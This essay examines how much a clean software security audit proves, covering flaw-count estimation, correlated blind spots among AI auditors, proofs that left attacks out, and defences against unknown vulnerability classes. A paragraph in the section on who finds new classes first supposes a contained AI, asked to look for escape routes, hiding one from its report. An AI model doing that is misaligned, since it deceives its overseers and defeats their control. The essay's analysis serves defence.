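If an audit has produced 200 findings, and 6 kinds of flaw appear only once among them, the estimated chance that the next finding will be a new kind of flaw is 6 ÷ 200, or 3%. This is because a finding picked at random from the 200 has exactly a 6 in 200 chance of being a kind missing from the other 199, and the next finding is in nearly the same situation, with 200 others to compare it with instead of 199. At that rate, a new kind would turn up after about 33 more findings on average.

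Böhme estimated the chance of finding a new path through the code while fuzzing an image library for a week. After 12 hours the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had come up exactly once, which gives an estimated 7 in a million chance that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours the estimate was below 1 in a million. By the end of the week the fuzzer had covered 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths without a crash. *Assurances in Software Testing* explains that when a search has exposed no errors, the estimated chance of finding a new path is an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose an error.

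Even if each input has only a tiny chance of reaching a new path, the risk can be large when an attacker is persistent. The fuzzer tried about 61 million inputs in the second half of the first day. At the rate estimated at the end of that day, another 61 million would reach at most about 49 new paths, any of which could contain a flaw.

Böhme limits the claim to inputs the fuzzer can generate and flaws its checks can detect, so a Spectre-like leak can't affect the estimate in an audit that looks for crashes. The estimate also depends on how finely people sort the findings. If they file all 200 under a few broad CWE headings, every kind may appear more than once, and the estimate then drops to zero even though nobody has searched further. An "unseen kind" is usually a well-known class that hasn't yet turned up in this audit.

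### What the overlap between two auditors shows

Another method, capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. It compares what two auditors found independently. Suppose the first finds 40 flaws and the second finds 50:

| | 20 flaws in common | 40 flaws in common |
|---|---|---|
| Different flaws found | 70 | 50 |
| Estimated total (40 × 50 ÷ flaws in common) | 100 | 50 |
| Estimated flaws remaining | 30 | 0 |

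In the first case, the second auditor found half of the flaws that the first auditor found. If it found half of all the flaws, and it found 50, then there are 100 in total. In the second case, it found every flaw that the first auditor found, which suggests that it missed none.

Software engineers have used this method to decide when to stop inspecting a document. The method needs at least four inspectors to produce suitable estimates, according to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014). *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) lists versions of the method that allow for differences in how hard bugs are to find and how good testers are at finding them.

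The simple version fails badly when both auditors have the same blind spots. Suppose the program contains 100 flaws, and both auditors run on a model that can't recognise 50 of them. The first finds 40 of the recognisable flaws and the second finds all 50, so they have 40 in common. The formula then estimates that the program had 50 flaws and that all of them have been found, although another 50 remain. The auditors' reports would look the same if they had found every flaw.

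### How similar AI auditors are

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. These results may not carry over to audits, but the agreement among more accurate models is discouraging because people will want to use the most accurate models as auditors.

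An experiment on auditing itself gives more support for using several companies' models. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, gave AI auditors 110 small programs that passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. One model flagged 10.7% of them in a single reading and 30.0% over eight readings. Three model families together flagged 48.2% over 20 readings. But the share of correct programs that the auditors wrongly flagged also rose, from 16% to 36%.

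Repeating an audit with one model can make the audit seem more thorough than it is. For another model in the experiment, the eighth reading added only 0.23 percentage points. That small gain doesn't show that few defects remained, because the model was set to vary its answers as little as possible and changed its verdict between readings on only 3 of the 110 programs.

Six model families and 40 readings still left 32 of the defective programs unflagged. Dong had two models look at the 57 programs that the first three families had all missed, and they agreed that in 44 cases the written specification did not settle what the program should do. This explanation came after the fact, and the defects were ordinary programming errors rather than vulnerabilities. But the same problem could affect security audits, because an auditor can hardly notice that a program violates a guarantee nobody has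 written down.

Other evidence suggests that using different models helps but doesn't remove every shared blind spot. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system whose instructions were both written and audited by models from the Claude family. A clean audit shows only that the instructions are consistent by that family's standards. Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI each missed different planted defects, but together they caught them all. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), however, every model tested, including those specialised in security, failed on some of the same code samples.

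Models may also share a weakness in auditing unfamiliar software. Schneier and Lie (2026) argue in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that models work best on code like their training data, such as browsers and popular open-source projects. A clean result is therefore probably least reliable for industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software. An attacker who knows one of those fields well could supply the expertise the model lacks.

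### Sound proofs that left something out

A mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of flaws without anyone finding each one, but it covers only what its model of the system includes.

WPA2, the standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks, is an example. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 researchers at Stanford proved that the key stays secret and that each side can be sure who the other is. Twelve years later Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published KRACK, an attack on the exchange.

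Radio messages get lost, so the access point may send the third message again. A phone that received it twice would install the same key twice, each time restarting the counter that is supposed to ensure every message is encrypted differently. An attacker who provoked such repeats could get two messages encrypted in the same way, which can reveal their contents. Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that this did not contradict the proof, because the key stayed secret and the proof's model did not include when, or how often, a phone installs it.

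Spectre exposed a similar gap. The operating-system kernel seL4 has a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. The proof assumes that the processor works correctly, and seL4's proofs of confidentiality leave out timing. These theorems remained true after Spectre, but they became less useful to anyone who relied on them to keep secrets. In 2019, engineers working on Google's V8 concluded in *Spectre is here to stay* that a programming language's rules could no longer keep data confidential on current processors.

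In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for such gaps in three distributed systems, programs that run across several computers, whose developers had proved the central parts correct. They found 16 bugs. None were in the proven protocols, so the proofs had evidently worked where they applied. Most of the bugs were in the unverified code that connects those protocols to the operating system and the network, and a few were in the specifications or the verification tools.

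AI can now produce very long machine-checked proofs, so verified software should become much more common. That will help against known kinds of flaw, but attackers will have more reason to focus on whatever the proofs don't cover.

AI auditors may be able to find some of these gaps too. In another of Dong's experiments, ordinary code checked whether the numbers in scientific reports matched the results files and logs behind them. It caught all 49 reports with a mismatch, but none of the 25 in which the report, results files and logs all contained the same false number. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, presumably because it could judge whether a result made sense.

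### The argument about superhuman attackers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for years that no amount of checking by weaker minds can make a system safe from a much stronger one. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), he criticises designers who imagine particular attacks and block them one at a time, instead of making security depend on as few assumptions as possible. For example, encrypting a password file protects it only if a thief doesn't also steal the encryption key. Storing only one-way scrambled versions of the passwords removes that assumption, because there is no key to steal.

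*AGI Ruin* (2022) adds that a defender may not recognise a superhuman strategy even after seeing it. Yudkowsky compares this to showing someone in the Middle Ages the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not expect cold air to come out, because the machine relies on physical laws they don't know. Similarly, before 2014 most programmers could have read every line of a Rowhammer attack and seen only a program that kept reading the same memory.

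In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use computer security, along with space probes and nuclear reactors, to explain why controlling superhuman AI would be so hard. Applied to audits, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The systems people rely on contain classes of vulnerability that nobody has discovered.
2. An attacker far more capable than the auditors will discover at least one of these classes before the defenders do.
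3. That class will give the attacker a way to reach whatever the defenders are protecting.
4. Therefore a system can pass every audit and still not be secure against this attacker.

The first premise is very likely true of ordinary computers. Between 1996 and 2018, people discovered timing attacks, fault attacks on RSA, attacks that extract information from error messages, Rowhammer and Spectre. It would be surprising if no new classes remained to be found, especially as each generation of hardware and software brings new assumptions. The premise is less certain for a small device with one simple function and no network connection, though nobody can show that such a device has no unknown classes of vulnerability.

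### Who would find a new class first

The history of Meltdown gives some support to the second premise. Researchers had the main ingredients of the attack for about eleven years before they found it, so a more capable attacker could have had it to themselves for much of that time. But once human researchers took the idea seriously, several teams found it within months, so a slightly better attacker might have gained very little time.

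The usual reply is that defenders can run the same AI models and find the flaws first. Carlini and colleagues expect this to work eventually. They compare language models to fuzzers, which people once feared would help attackers but became an important part of defence. They also warn that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly. Defenders have some advantages, such as access to the source code and, for now, early access to the strongest models. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography before any known attacker did.

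Finding a flaw first is of little use if nobody fixes it in time. Stenberg (2026) says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that all of curl's key maintainers feel overloaded, and that 11 of the bugs Anthropic's scanner reported in November were still unfixed about two weeks later. A new class of vulnerability would be harder to fix than any of these bugs, because it might require changes to thousands of products. Attackers also have less checking to do. *Vulnerability Finding* points out that they can tolerate many false alarms, because they have to build a working exploit anyway.

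The strength of the reply also depends on who the attacker is. It is strong against criminals who use last year's models, weaker against a government with its own frontier model, and weakest if the attacker is the AI system that the defenders are trying to contain. In that last case, the defenders would have to ask their most capable model to look for ways out of its own confinement, and a model working against them could leave one out of its report. Weaker models could check the report, but then weaker auditors would again be facing a stronger attacker.

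Theory doesn't settle the matter for either side. CSET notes that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it is secure. That limit applies to a superhuman attacker as much as to an auditor, and people can still write particular programs that are simple enough to analyse fully.

### Whether the attack reaches anything valuable

The third premise is the easiest to challenge, because a new class of vulnerability seldom gives an attacker everything at once. Rowhammer requires a way to affect the target's memory, and Spectre reads data without changing it. Speed can also limit an attacker. Copying a one-terabyte file, roughly the size of a large AI model, would take about 5,800 years at TONTOU's 5.47 bytes a second and about 23 days at Meltdown's top speed of 503 kilobytes a second.

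Many of the most valuable secrets are small. TONTOU could read a 32-byte encryption key in about six seconds once it had located the key, allowing for some errors. The key might then unlock a large file. An attacker might also avoid the computer's defences by persuading or bribing someone with access, which audits of code and hardware don't cover.

Defenders often add layers of protection. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each of three layers, and the layers fail independently, the chance of getting through all three is 0.1%. But if all three depend on the same false assumption, such as that the processor keeps programs apart, and an attacker has a 10% chance of exploiting it, the chance of getting through all three is at least 10%. An audit that tests each layer separately could easily miss this difference.

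A clean audit can't guarantee security against a much more capable attacker. But such an attacker won't necessarily succeed against every design, because success depends on what the system exposes and what each weakness would let the attacker do.

### Do the bugs run out?

Fixing known kinds of flaw should at least remove the easiest ways for attackers to get in. It can also block some new kinds of attack, since these often start from an ordinary flaw. Return-oriented programming, for example, needs something like a buffer overflow to start. How much this helps depends on whether auditors can find nearly all of these flaws or whether many will always remain.

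RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) examines how long flaws unknown to their vendors survive and how often somebody else finds them, using a private collection of more than 200 exploits. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average, and the chance of one becoming public in its first 90 days was below 1%, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. RAND estimated that about 5.7% of a stockpile would become public in a year.

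So little overlap suggests a large pool of flaws, by the logic of capture–recapture. Defenders could fix hundreds without fixing the ones an attacker already has. But the collection was small and perhaps unusual, and as Lawfare points out, the study could not count flaws that other secretive groups had also found. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris found a higher rate of overlap in public records in the same year. Of the more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in their set, 15% to 20% were independently rediscovered within a year.

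AI has probably made duplicate discoveries more common. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) links the duplicates that curl now receives to people running the same tools. Frequent duplicates would once have suggested that few undiscovered vulnerabilities remained, but now they may mean only that everyone is searching in the same way.

Curl's record in 2026 shows that a quiet period can be misleading. Mythos's first scan, in May, found one vulnerability. By late June, curl had issued a release with 18 CVEs, the most in any release until then, according to AISLE (2026). After the quiet weeks of August, the October release had 24, another record. Stenberg noted that these had accumulated in a cycle two weeks shorter than usual. In a later weekly email, he wrote that 18 more were waiting for the next release by mid-November.

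These numbers don't prove that curl has an endless supply of flaws, because more people were searching with better tools and developers were still changing the code. Most of the flaws were also minor, and Stenberg remarks that AI tends to find problems that no user has ever run into. But anyone who took the August lull as evidence that few flaws were left would have been proved wrong within days. A fall in discoveries is more convincing evidence if it continues after new models, methods and people join the search.

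### Defences that cover unknown classes

Some defences work against attacks nobody has thought of yet, because they remove something that a whole family of attacks needs. Running sensitive work on a separate computer blocks most attacks that depend on sharing a processor or memory with a hostile program, including Spectre, Rowhammer and undiscovered attacks of the same kind. KAISER, the Linux patch that separated programs from the kernel's memory, did this on a smaller scale and stopped most of Meltdown before the patch's designers knew of the attack.

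*Memory-safe languages* remove another common source of vulnerabilities. Stenberg thinks such a language could probably have prevented curl's serious September flaw, although rewriting curl in one would be an enormous job and introduce new problems for some time. The protection also has exceptions, as the flaw that Mythos Preview found in a virtual-machine program showed.

Deleting code often takes less work than rewriting it. In November curl dropped support for NTLM, an old login method, which removed that feature as a target for attackers.

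*Vulnerability Finding* recommends assuming that every program already has a working exploit and limiting what an attacker gains from it. The essay suggests dividing software into smaller compartments than most companies use today. For example, a remote login program for administrators can accept connections in one process and run each session in another, so that breaking into one does less damage. Tools also exist to confine a single third-party component within a larger program.

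This is close to Yudkowsky's advice to rely on fewer assumptions, so the two sides disagree mainly about how far that advice can go. Isolation also rests on assumptions. Researchers have recovered cryptographic keys from a computer's sound and electromagnetic radiation, which a software barrier doesn't block. A completely isolated system is also seldom useful, because people eventually have to read its output and act on it, and an attacker might use any channel left open for that purpose.

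AI can help with this kind of defence, for instance by translating old code into safer languages or finding unused features. Such work may do more against unknown classes of vulnerability than more bug hunting, although it would add less to the count of vulnerabilities fixed.

### What an honest audit statement would contain

An empty list of findings tells a customer very little. A useful statement would explain what the auditors did and what they left out. For an imaginary file-sharing program, it might include the following:

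| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 4.2, only the code that handles network traffic |
| Oracles | Memory errors, and any case where one user can read another's files |
| Assumptions | The hardware works as documented, and the attacker can send traffic but can't run code on the server |
| Independence | Two AI auditors built on the same model, and one human reviewer |
| Measured performance | Found 17 of 20 planted flaws of known kinds and raised 6 false alarms |
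| Rejected reports | 31, with the reason for each |
| Not examined | Timing leaks, hardware faults, borrowed components and the update server |
| Date | November 2026, with the models then available |

The detection rate should be reported with the number of false alarms, because an auditor could catch every planted flaw by flagging everything. The auditor's instructions should be reported too, because they can change the rate. In one of Dong's tests, the auditor flagged 25 defective programs out of 56, up from 10, after a sentence was added telling it to look for what the visible tests did not cover. The rate also applies only to the kinds of flaw that somebody knew how to plant.

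The auditors should also say what would make them withdraw their conclusion, such as a new attack on the processor or a stronger model finding something they missed. A customer could then take precautions against whatever the audit didn't test. In this example, nobody tested for timing leaks, so a hospital storing patient records might run the program on a server it doesn't share with anyone else.
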